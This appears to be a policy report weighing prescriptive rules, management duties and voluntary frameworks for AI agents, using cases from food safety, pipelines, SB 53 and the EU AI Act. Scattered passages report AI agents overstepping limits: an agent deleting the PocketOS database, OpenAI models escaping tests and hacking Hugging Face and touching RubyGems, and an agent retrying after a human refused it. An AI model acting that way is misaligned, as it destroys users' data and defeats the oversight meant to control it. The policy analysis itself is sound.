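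Much of China's other work on agents is voluntary too. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) reports eight national documents, all issued as guidance, on how agents identify themselves and connect to each other. A draft standard from July recommends identity checks and access control when agents interact (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists hijacked credentials and excessive permissions among the risks of agents. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a "self-discipline" convention (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). China therefore seems to be keeping its heaviest requirements for sensitive sectors, with a mandatory baseline to follow.

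The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. *AI Identity* (2026) noted in April that the country had no federal legislation on AI identity. President Trump's June executive order on advanced models rules out mandatory licensing.

### Why make controls compulsory and specific

Supporters of prescriptive rules argue first that an inspector can test most of the controls they require directly, without judging whether a company's overall approach is reasonable.

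| Control | What a rule might require | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped, revocable credentials | Each token opens one service and the owner can cancel it | Try the token on another service, then cancel it and try again |
| Isolation | The agent cannot reach files or networks outside its sandbox | Attempt both from inside the sandbox |
| Enforcement outside the model | Separate software blocks listed actions | Send a forbidden command and see whether it runs |
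| Tamper-evident logs | An outside party holds a checkpoint | Alter an entry in a copy and see whether verification fails |
| A way to stop the agent | The agent halts within a set time | Run a timed drill |
| A limit on autonomy | The agent stays below a set score | No accepted test exists yet |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can easily verify that a company ran a test or completed a document, but whether this makes anyone safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which processes would prevent harm. Technical restrictions on an agent are less exposed to this problem than paperwork, because the inspector tests the restriction itself. The paper also concludes that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be sufficient, and that companies have to restrict the agent's scope by technical means.

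Binding rules also reach companies that would never volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) makes this point about the June executive order, under which developers may submit new models for government review but face no legal penalty if they don't. Voluntary frameworks probably miss a larger share of the businesses that run agents, which get less publicity than the leading developers. When an agent deletes a database, these businesses' customers may bear much of the loss, though they had no say over the token it used. However, no agency could inspect every company with a coding agent, so most firms would encounter the rule through contracts, audits or an investigation after an accident.

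Competition gives companies a reason to skimp on safety, even if they are willing to invest in it. Suppose two start-ups sell agents that handle refunds. One isolates its agent and pays an engineer to adjust the isolation whenever the agent gets a new tool. The other gives its agent unrestricted access to the customer's systems and charges 10% less. The buyer may see no difference until something goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, a form of isolation, as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A rule that bound both start-ups would remove the second one's advantage, provided it also applied to foreign suppliers selling to the same customers.

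Small companies may benefit from rules that specify which safeguards are sufficient. Reed and colleagues report that British regulators' work on autonomous AI has not gone beyond research papers and consultations. Companies are therefore reluctant to build safeguards that might not work and might not meet expectations they have to guess. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret those expectations, but a start-up with six employees would probably prefer a short list of requirements. ACT's concern about costs still applies, because requirements written with a large cloud company in mind could be worse for the start-up than having none.

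Easy inspection and clarity for small firms are reasons to make rules specific, though a detailed voluntary checklist would provide much of both. Reluctant firms and undercutting are reasons to make rules binding, but a binding performance standard or management duty would also address those problems. The case for a prescriptive rule is therefore strongest where a problem requires both specific instructions and compulsion.

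### When it pays to settle the details in advance

The standard economic treatment of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes laws by when officials decide what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, they decide before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides much of it afterwards. Kaplow's "standard" is therefore closest to a general duty, and a performance standard with a number in it, such as a limit of one destructive change in 10,000 runs, counts as a rule.

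A rule costs more to write than a standard because officials have to study the problem and settle the details. A standard costs more to use because everyone it covers has to predict what a court will decide, and courts have to examine the question in each case. The government pays to write a rule only once, but the costs of using a standard recur, so the choice depends largely on how often the law will be applied. In simplified form, if a rule costs an extra *D* to write and saves *s* each time somebody applies it, it is worth writing when *n* × *s* exceeds *D*, where *n* is the number of applications.

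Thousands of companies give similar coding agents scoped credentials for similar databases, and the danger is much the same in each. Suppose a regulator spends an extra $5 million on a rule specifying what those credentials may allow, and each company saves $2,000 in legal and technical advice. The rule pays for itself once 2,500 companies have used it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Under a vague law, some will skip the advice and guess.

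An emergency stop for an agent that operates an electricity network is a rare case. Freezing the agent between two switching operations might cut off power to a city, whereas freezing a coding agent halfway through a task is usually harmless. The right procedure depends on the network, and a country may have only a few operators. If a detailed rule saved 20 operators $50,000 each, the total would be $1 million, well short of the $5 million spent on drafting it. A broad duty to be able to stop the agent safely would be cheaper, and engineers at each operator would work out the details.

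The electricity case is no less dangerous for being rare, and a court verdict after a blackout would come too late for the people affected. A regulator could instead examine each operator's plan before the agent starts work. This would cost more per case, but there are few cases. The calculation for coding agents would not hold if suppliers replaced tokens with another technology after a year, because the regulator would have to pay for a new rule before the old one had earned back its cost.

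### What industry recommends but does not want required

Industry's advice to NIST overlaps heavily with the list of candidate rules. A Technology Policy Institute survey found that the most commonly recommended set of controls was least privilege, isolation and governance of the agent while it runs, and it lists Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk as supporters. The bodies it lists as wanting guidance kept voluntary are mostly trade associations, so no company appears on both lists. In a single filing, however, TechNet opposes prescriptive mandates and recommends several of the same controls.

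A company can consistently isolate its own agents and still fear that a regulator would define isolation badly, apply it to trivial uses or fine companies for technical lapses. But the overlap weakens the claim that nobody yet knows which safeguards are worth having. Much of the dispute over these basic controls is about who should be able to compel whom. The agreement deserves somewhat less weight, though, because Okta sells identity software and Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and both could profit from a requirement to buy them.

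### A rule that a person must approve every action

A legislature worried about agents might well start by requiring human approval for every action, but people who see hundreds of approval prompts stop reading them. The rule is short and sounds safe, and an inspector could check compliance by matching each action to a recorded approval. It might have saved the PocketOS database if somebody had read the delete command before approving it.

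Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. In a more worrying test by the company, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software blog. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic published its figures to justify replacing most manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

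Other researchers have found the same weakness, to varying degrees. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who received prompts approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, about 40%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval. Others involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file.

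Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that they approved more of agents' code over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper cannot rule out that some of this was justified trust in agents that had done well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver. Even a refusal may achieve little. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests and then watched it try another approach.

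A company could therefore obey the rule, keep a complete record of approvals and be hardly any safer. The main danger of prescriptive rules is that a legislature will choose a control that sounds right but does little, and oblige everyone to spend money on it. The rule could also do harm if companies relied on the approvals and neglected better safeguards.

CCIA's suggestion to require approval only for consequential steps would probably work better. Hyrax reports that the users who approve 97% of individual prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people pay attention when a decision is worth their time. Several companies, including Docusign, asked NIST to match human oversight to the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

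Supporters of prescriptive rules can also choose controls that do not depend on people staying attentive. An access token without delete permission blocks deletions as reliably on the hundredth command as on the first, and a 48-hour holding period gives people time to notice a mistake. Financial regulators already require automatic limits on trading software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) agrees that a sandbox can keep an agent within bounds without constantly prompting the user, but only if someone has configured it correctly.

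That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In the experiment on user-written policies, some participants set the agent's permissions in advance. In the first randomised group of 94 people, those policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did, although only 16 people were in the policy group and the margin of error was wide. A law that only required every company to write a permission policy might therefore make things worse. The law would also have to set some permissions itself, for instance by banning tokens that can delete production data without a delay. The regulator would then have to set the boundary correctly, because every company that complied would repeat any mistake.

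## The case for making developers write and follow their own safety plans

The third proposal, a management duty, would let each company choose its own safeguards, as a voluntary framework does, but would require it to do the work of choosing them.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how such a duty works in American meat and poultry plants. Under 1996 rules from the US Department of Agriculture, a plant maps its production on a flow chart and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then finds the points where it can control those hazards, sets a limit at each, and decides how often to check it and what to do when a reading is outside the limit. For cooked meat, the limit might be a minimum oven temperature. The plant does not need approval for its plan, but inspectors can read it, examine the records and take samples. A company could similarly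 list every place where a coding agent can change something and set a limit at each, such as ten deletions an hour.

### When plans work better than rules or targets

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of instrument depends mainly on how uniform and technologically stable an industry is, and on how easily the government can measure the results it cares about. When firms are alike and their technology is stable, a prescriptive rule can work well because one method will suit most of them. When results are easy to measure, a performance standard lets each firm find its own least expensive way to comply. When firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, both instruments work poorly, and the case for requiring firms to write and follow their own plans is strongest.

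A firm usually knows its own operations better than the government does, but it may have little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer therefore model two decisions. The firm first decides whether to pay for a plan, knowing only roughly what carrying it out would bring. Once it has the plan and knows the real costs and benefits, it decides whether to carry it out. What the law needs to require depends on which of these steps the firm would take anyway.

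| Would the firm plan anyway? | Would it carry out the plan anyway? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, so voluntary guidance is enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to show what the firm found |
| No | No | Both |

Supporters of voluntary frameworks expect the top row to apply, while Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. PocketOS arguably belonged in the second row, because a company that found a stray token capable of deleting its own database would almost certainly have removed it. A legal duty to look for such risks might have been enough. When an agent's mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, the law may also have to make the company pay for the fix.

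A law that enforced only the plans companies chose to write could discourage them from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a danger only to the public, which the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. The law therefore has to require companies to write plans as well as follow them. Even then, firms have a reason to leave out dangers that would be expensive to fix, so regulators need ways to see what firms found, such as protection for whistleblowers and penalties for falsifying data.

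### Why general-purpose AI seems to fit

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that general-purpose AI meets both conditions. They compare a large AI model to a Swiss army knife, because its makers intend it for many uses and cannot foresee them all. Models also differ in their architecture, data and training, and small changes to any of these can alter how a model behaves. Regulators could not know enough to specify how every model should work or what people may do with it. Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to agents, which they liken to experts who take on highly varied tasks.

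They are almost as doubtful about performance standards, which can work when a system has one narrow job, such as taking restaurant orders. If the restaurant also lets it answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and a standard for taking orders would not cover that risk. The regulator would have to foresee every such problem and devise a test for it. Liability avoids that difficulty but applies only after harm, and a victim may struggle to show whether the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the user was at fault. That leaves management duties, which they call "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" so much variety.

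Like TechNet's warning about outdated mandates, this argument is good against rules on how to build models but weaker against limits on what an agent can access. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum accept targeted prescriptive rules for well-understood problems, as long as developers also have a duty to manage the remaining risks. For agents, many risks remain, including harmful sequences of individually harmless steps.

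### Whether planning laws change what firms do

In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws requiring factories to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under the laws with the others. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

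Bennear compared changes over time, so the result probably does not just reflect those states having cleaner factories to begin with. But those states may have been pressing industry in other ways. Because the plants reported their own releases, Bennear also checked whether they had started reporting on fewer chemicals.

The Massachusetts law was weak because it required companies to write a plan but not to follow it or make it public. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects probably saved money, which would put the firms in the second row of the table. An AI company whose plan calls for delaying a profitable product has less reason to follow it.

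Bennear could count pounds of chemicals, but no comparable register covers the harm that agents cause. Regulators have a reason to choose a management duty when results are hard to measure, but the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether the duty works. Early gains might also fade. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms' efforts can slacken when regulators stop paying attention.

### State laws on frontier developers

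California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It leaves the choice of safeguards to the developers but holds them to their own commitments. As signed, it allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

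The New Republic reports that the law defines a catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The risks it addresses include a model evading the control of its developer or user, which applies directly to agents. The PocketOS deletion fell far below that threshold, though, and a small business that only runs an agent does not have to write a plan.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and an Illinois law also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. When the New York law was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its central requirement as a published "safety and security protocol". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center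 still thinks the three states may set a national standard in practice, because many developers will probably comply with the strictest common requirements.

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) add in *Trust but Verify* that regulators acting today know little about the risks, and that disclosures will give them evidence for later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and government bodies check the companies' claims.

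Checking whether developers follow their plans is the weak part of this approach. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, so whistleblowers may help less than the law suggests. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a penalty affects a firm's decisions only in proportion to the chance that somebody detects the violation. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

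The law's narrow scope became a problem in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the incident, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Flexible company plans do not help with incidents that the statute leaves out. Changing the statute's definitions may also be slow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general revise them, while the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

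California is investigating the hack anyway. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If SB 53 does not apply, the investigation presumably relies on other laws. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, it would have required third-party audits and shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

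### How prescriptive the EU AI Act is

Coglianese and Crum point out that the EU AI Act's central requirement for high-risk systems, in Article 9, is a management duty. It leaves the important decisions to the company, as does much of the rest of the Act, although critics often call the Act prescriptive and parts of it are.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Avoid listed uses, such as social scoring by governments | Prescriptive rule |
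| Article 9 | Identify, evaluate and manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life | Management duty |
| Article 10 | Use training data with suitable statistical properties | Prescriptive rule |
| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Prescriptive rule with the method left open |
| Article 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness | Performance standard without a number |
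| Rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Management duty |

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues report that European standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry, expected to finish them in the last quarter of 2026. The delay contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. The accuracy standard sets out metrics and methods but does not specify the score a system needs to go on sale.

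Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk ones. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, which include education and the administration of justice. A coding agent that can delete a company's database would probably not be high-risk. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses.

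The Act also regulates agents through the models inside them. Developers of the most capable models are presumed to comply with the law if they follow the voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer tests the model, including with the tools an agent would use, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It also gives the EU's AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

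National authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, and the AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to seek to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the European Commission began by formally requesting information about security, external testing and monitoring. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

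It is unclear how far these powers cover harm a model causes before its release. The Commission says developers' obligations start with the model's large training run and last until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and centres on what companies place on the market or put into service. This matters for agents because several of the year's most serious incidents happened during testing.

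### How much discretion to leave companies

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act gives companies too much discretion. Under the code, developers choose "appropriate" measures and justify them. The code suggests but does not require safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents. Companies also classify most systems themselves and usually assess their own compliance. In one study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI, so even a conscientious company may misclassify its system.

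Lawmakers can reduce this discretion without giving up the management duty. Massachusetts asked factories only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents, by contrast, require written instructions on eight subjects, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. A rule for agents could require every plan to cover stray credentials, irreversible actions and changes of model. The US Department of Agriculture combines its planning rules with limits on salmonella and *E. coli*. Coglianese and Lazer warn that each added detail reduces flexibility somewhat, while a vague duty is difficult to enforce fairly and makes it easier for companies to win over inspectors.

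### When no single company controls the agent

Several companies usually share control of an agent, and none of them sees the whole risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". In the PocketOS case, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each have written a sensible plan that assumed another company would prevent the loss.

The AI Act divides duties among model developers, system providers and the organisations that use the systems, but leaves gaps. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight and explain what the user should do, but the Act does not clearly require the user to implement complex oversight measures. Providers may also know too little about the underlying model to design good oversight. Suppliers of the tools an agent uses mostly fall outside the Act's main categories, so their cooperation depends largely on contracts. Reporting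 an incident can also be difficult, because the duty applies only when someone can establish a causal link to the system or model.

Defenders of management duties can answer that food also passes through many firms, and each plant must analyse the hazards that arise after the food enters its premises. An agent law could give each company a duty for the part it controls. Recent amendments to the AI Act move toward this by requiring the original provider, in most cases, to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access when another company adapts its system for a high-risk use.

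The comparison with food has limits, because an agent moves between companies' systems and a hazard may arise only when those systems are combined. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information at the AI Office, which would help regulators notice such hazards but would not stop an agent mid-task. For a few shared points of control, a prescriptive rule may be simpler. For example, a requirement that cloud providers delay irreversible deletions would have applied to Railway regardless of what Cursor or PocketOS had written in their plans.

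### Whether regulators can judge the plans

A management duty saves the government from writing detailed rules, but someone still has to judge whether each company's plan is good. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Office has enough people to do this for agents. In late 2025 it had 125 staff, spread across six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people who mainly study the risks of agents. Senior technical jobs at the Office pay about $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while technical roles pay $200,000 to $340,000 at METR and often more at the AI companies. The Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power to run its own tests.

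More money would help regulators, and the experts who led the drafting of the code proposed 200 staff to implement the Act. Regulators can also use outside auditors, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it experimented with using insurers' engineers to audit chemical plants. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that their approach needs well-funded regulators with top technical talent. They and Gardhouse's team disagree more about whether governments will provide these resources than about whether they are needed.

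Experience in the meat industry suggests that regulators need expert staff as well as enough staff. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant under its jurisdiction, but a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans. Judging an AI developer's plan is probably harder. To assess a plan for preventing loss of control, an inspector needs to know almost as much about the model as the people who wrote the plan.

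## Whether voluntary frameworks are adopted and work: evidence from cybersecurity

NIST published the first version of its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, so auditors and researchers have had more than a decade to study whether organisations use voluntary guidance and whether it makes them safer. Cybersecurity is also the closest precedent for AI agents, because NIST is adapting the framework for them.

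### Who uses the NIST framework

The US government classes 16 sectors, including water, energy and banking, as critical infrastructure and gives each a lead federal agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has checked several times whether those agencies know who uses the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported in 2018 that none of them had measured adoption. A trade association and some universities had tried, but nobody had produced a figure for a whole sector. Officials put this down partly to the framework being voluntary, which means companies don't have to answer questions about whether they use it.

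GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) added interviews with 12 organisations, all of which used the framework at least in part. They reported varying benefits, such as a better understanding of their risks. The framework can evidently help some organisations, but interviews with 12 willing organisations can't show how widely it has been adopted.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that agencies had determined adoption of the framework among at least some organisations in three of the 16 sectors: defence contracting, government facilities and water. In two of these, the organisations had little choice about adopting it. The Department of Defense counted contracts and found that about 95% contained a clause requiring the contractor to follow a NIST security standard, which the department had matched to the framework. The clause does not prove that the contractor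 complied, and the department's inspector general had found in 2019 that the department did not track compliance consistently.

The government facilities sector includes federal agencies, and a presidential order of May 2017 required them to plan how to implement the framework. A year later, officials rated 71 of 96 agencies at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of it. Making an outcome-based framework compulsory did not get agencies to use all of it within a year.

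### The 32% increase at water utilities

Water was therefore the only sector where use of the framework was voluntary and someone had measured it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered utilities a security assessment and help with an action plan. By October 2021, it counted 146 of 264 eligible utilities as having adopted the framework. These utilities reported carrying out 38% of the activities the agency had drawn from the framework at their first assessment, and 50% after two follow-up assessments. The gain was 12 percentage points, or about 32% of the starting level, and GAO's summary used the 32% figure.

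The figure does not show how much of the improvement the framework caused. The utilities had asked for the assessments, and managers who ask for one have probably already decided to spend money on security. They might have made the same improvements with a different checklist, or with none. The average also leaves out utilities that did not complete all three assessments, including any that lost interest.

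Utilities outside the programme may also have been improving, because ransomware was in the news and a 2018 federal law required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 12-point gain would have happened without the programme. Even a fair comparison would measure the combined effect of the framework, assessor and action plan, so the result might not apply to a utility that downloads the framework and has no assessor.

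The utilities also reported activities, such as training staff or writing a list of best practices, rather than attacks. A utility could do both and still leave a pump controller open to the internet. Starks (2026), in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that hackers attacked the water sector's operational technology, the equipment that runs things like pumps and valves, in the summer of 2026. To test the EPA's programme properly, an analyst would have to compare how often such attacks succeeded at utilities in the programme and at similar utilities outside it.

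### Newer figures on adoption

GAO has kept asking the agencies for evidence of adoption and improvement, and its published notes on their progress run to June 2026.

| Sector | Latest information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Hospitals in a survey had adopted 70.7% of the framework (2023) | Covers only hospitals that replied |
| Defence contractors | Related security practices improved by 42% on average (2024) | Covers only firms that had repeated an assessment |
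| Energy | The department relies on indirect signs of improvement (April 2026) | It had given GAO no documents by June 2026 |
| Food and agriculture | Extent of adoption unknown (January 2025) | Companies were unwilling to share information |
| Finance | No measure of adoption (February 2025) | The Treasury cannot compel firms to answer |

Many companies do appear to use the framework. In surveys that GAO described in 2022, 63 of 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses used it, as did about 71% of respondents from energy companies. But people who answer surveys about security are probably more interested in it than people who don't. When the Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector, it got too few replies to use.

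Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms were unlikely to implement the framework unless their regulators required it. This is only the officials' opinion, but it is consistent with the filings to NIST on agents, in which banks valued voluntary guidance partly because it would help them meet existing duties.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, has somewhat firmer data because it scans organisations' systems instead of asking about them. It has published baseline security goals that match practices in the NIST framework, and it offers free scans to organisations that enrol. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that enrolment rose by 300% in communications and by more than 200% in water, emergency services and critical manufacturing. The average number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit also fell among enrolled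 organisations. The scans may account for much of this fall, because they show each organisation which flaws to fix even if it doesn't use the framework.

Good incident data would be stronger evidence of whether the framework works than any survey of practices. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make critical infrastructure companies report serious cyberattacks, but *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found that key details of the rule implementing it were still uncertain in late September 2026. Until such reports exist, neither supporters nor critics of the framework can show how it affects the number of successful attacks.

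### Pipelines: from guidelines to binding outcomes

Pipeline operators have worked under voluntary guidance, detailed rules and flexible rules in turn. Before 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline as well as airport security, relied on voluntary guidelines. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel from Houston to the Southeast. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company stopped the pipeline, and parts of the region ran short of petrol. Colonial's chief executive later told the Senate that the attackers had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password, without the second identity check that security guides had long recommended.

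TSA issued its first directive that same month. A later version of it, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, requires operators to report incidents to CISA, keep a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. The second directive, of 19 July 2021, was more detailed and required operators to put specified protections in place, write a contingency plan and test their defences every year. TSA drew some of those protections from NIST's guidelines, so part of a binding rule came from voluntary guidance.

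Oil and gas groups complained that the TSA's requirements ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. The complaint was reasonable, because installing an update can mean restarting the equipment that controls a pipeline, and an operator may have to wait months to do that safely. An office can restart its laptops overnight.

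In 2022 TSA revised the second directive to make it "more performance-based and less prescriptive", according to a Federal Register notice, but kept it binding. Each operator's implementation plan must include measures to identify critical systems, divide networks, control access and monitor continuously, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the security company Dragos. Dividing the networks is meant to keep an intruder in the billing system from reaching the valves, but each operator can choose how to do it.

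Despite the "performance-based" label, none of these measures is a measured result. The directive is closest to a management duty with required contents, like the EPA's rules on chemical accidents.

TSA has kept the directive in force by renewing it. TSA's *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024) applied it to designated oil and gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reports that TSA confirmed the extension just before the change of administration in January 2025. The new administration kept the requirements, and another version took effect in May 2025.

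By early 2026, operators had to submit a plan for assessing their defences every year and get TSA's approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. TSA expected about 100 respondents to spend a combined 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork. That is roughly 800 hours each, or a little under half of one employee's working year. A large pipeline company can easily spare the time, but the loss would be noticeable at a start-up with six employees.

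The Colonial attack is good evidence that voluntary guidelines can leave a basic security gap at a company whose failure affects millions of people. However, it is only one case, and people remember it because the attack succeeded. TSA replaced its detailed requirements in 2022, about a year after issuing them, which is evidence that binding rules don't have to stay rigid. Nobody has shown which version made pipelines safer. The directives covered all designated operators at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison, and attacks that stop a pipeline are too rare for a before-and-after count to be informative.

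Officials have not concluded that every sector needs mandatory cybersecurity rules like those for pipelines. Geller (2026), in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*, reports that in September 2026 the White House presented a water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as a model for the country.

### An order to fix listed flaws by a deadline

Software updates provide the most useful figures on a narrow mandate. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to private companies. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix security flaws before 2015. A 2015 order gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws, and a 2019 order cut this to 15.

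Both orders relied on scores for how severe a flaw might be. In November 2021 CISA changed its approach because attackers exploit only about 4% of known flaws and some of those have modest scores. It began publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using, and ordered agencies to fix each one by a date listed there. Most deadlines since early 2022 have been three weeks.

Any company can read the catalogue and its deadlines, but only federal agencies have to meet them, so the order provides something close to a direct comparison between a binding rule and voluntary guidance. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, made this comparison using internet scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security. Federal agencies fixed a 63% larger share of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, an average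 gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the date 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. Organisations overall fixed only 40% of listed flaws on time.

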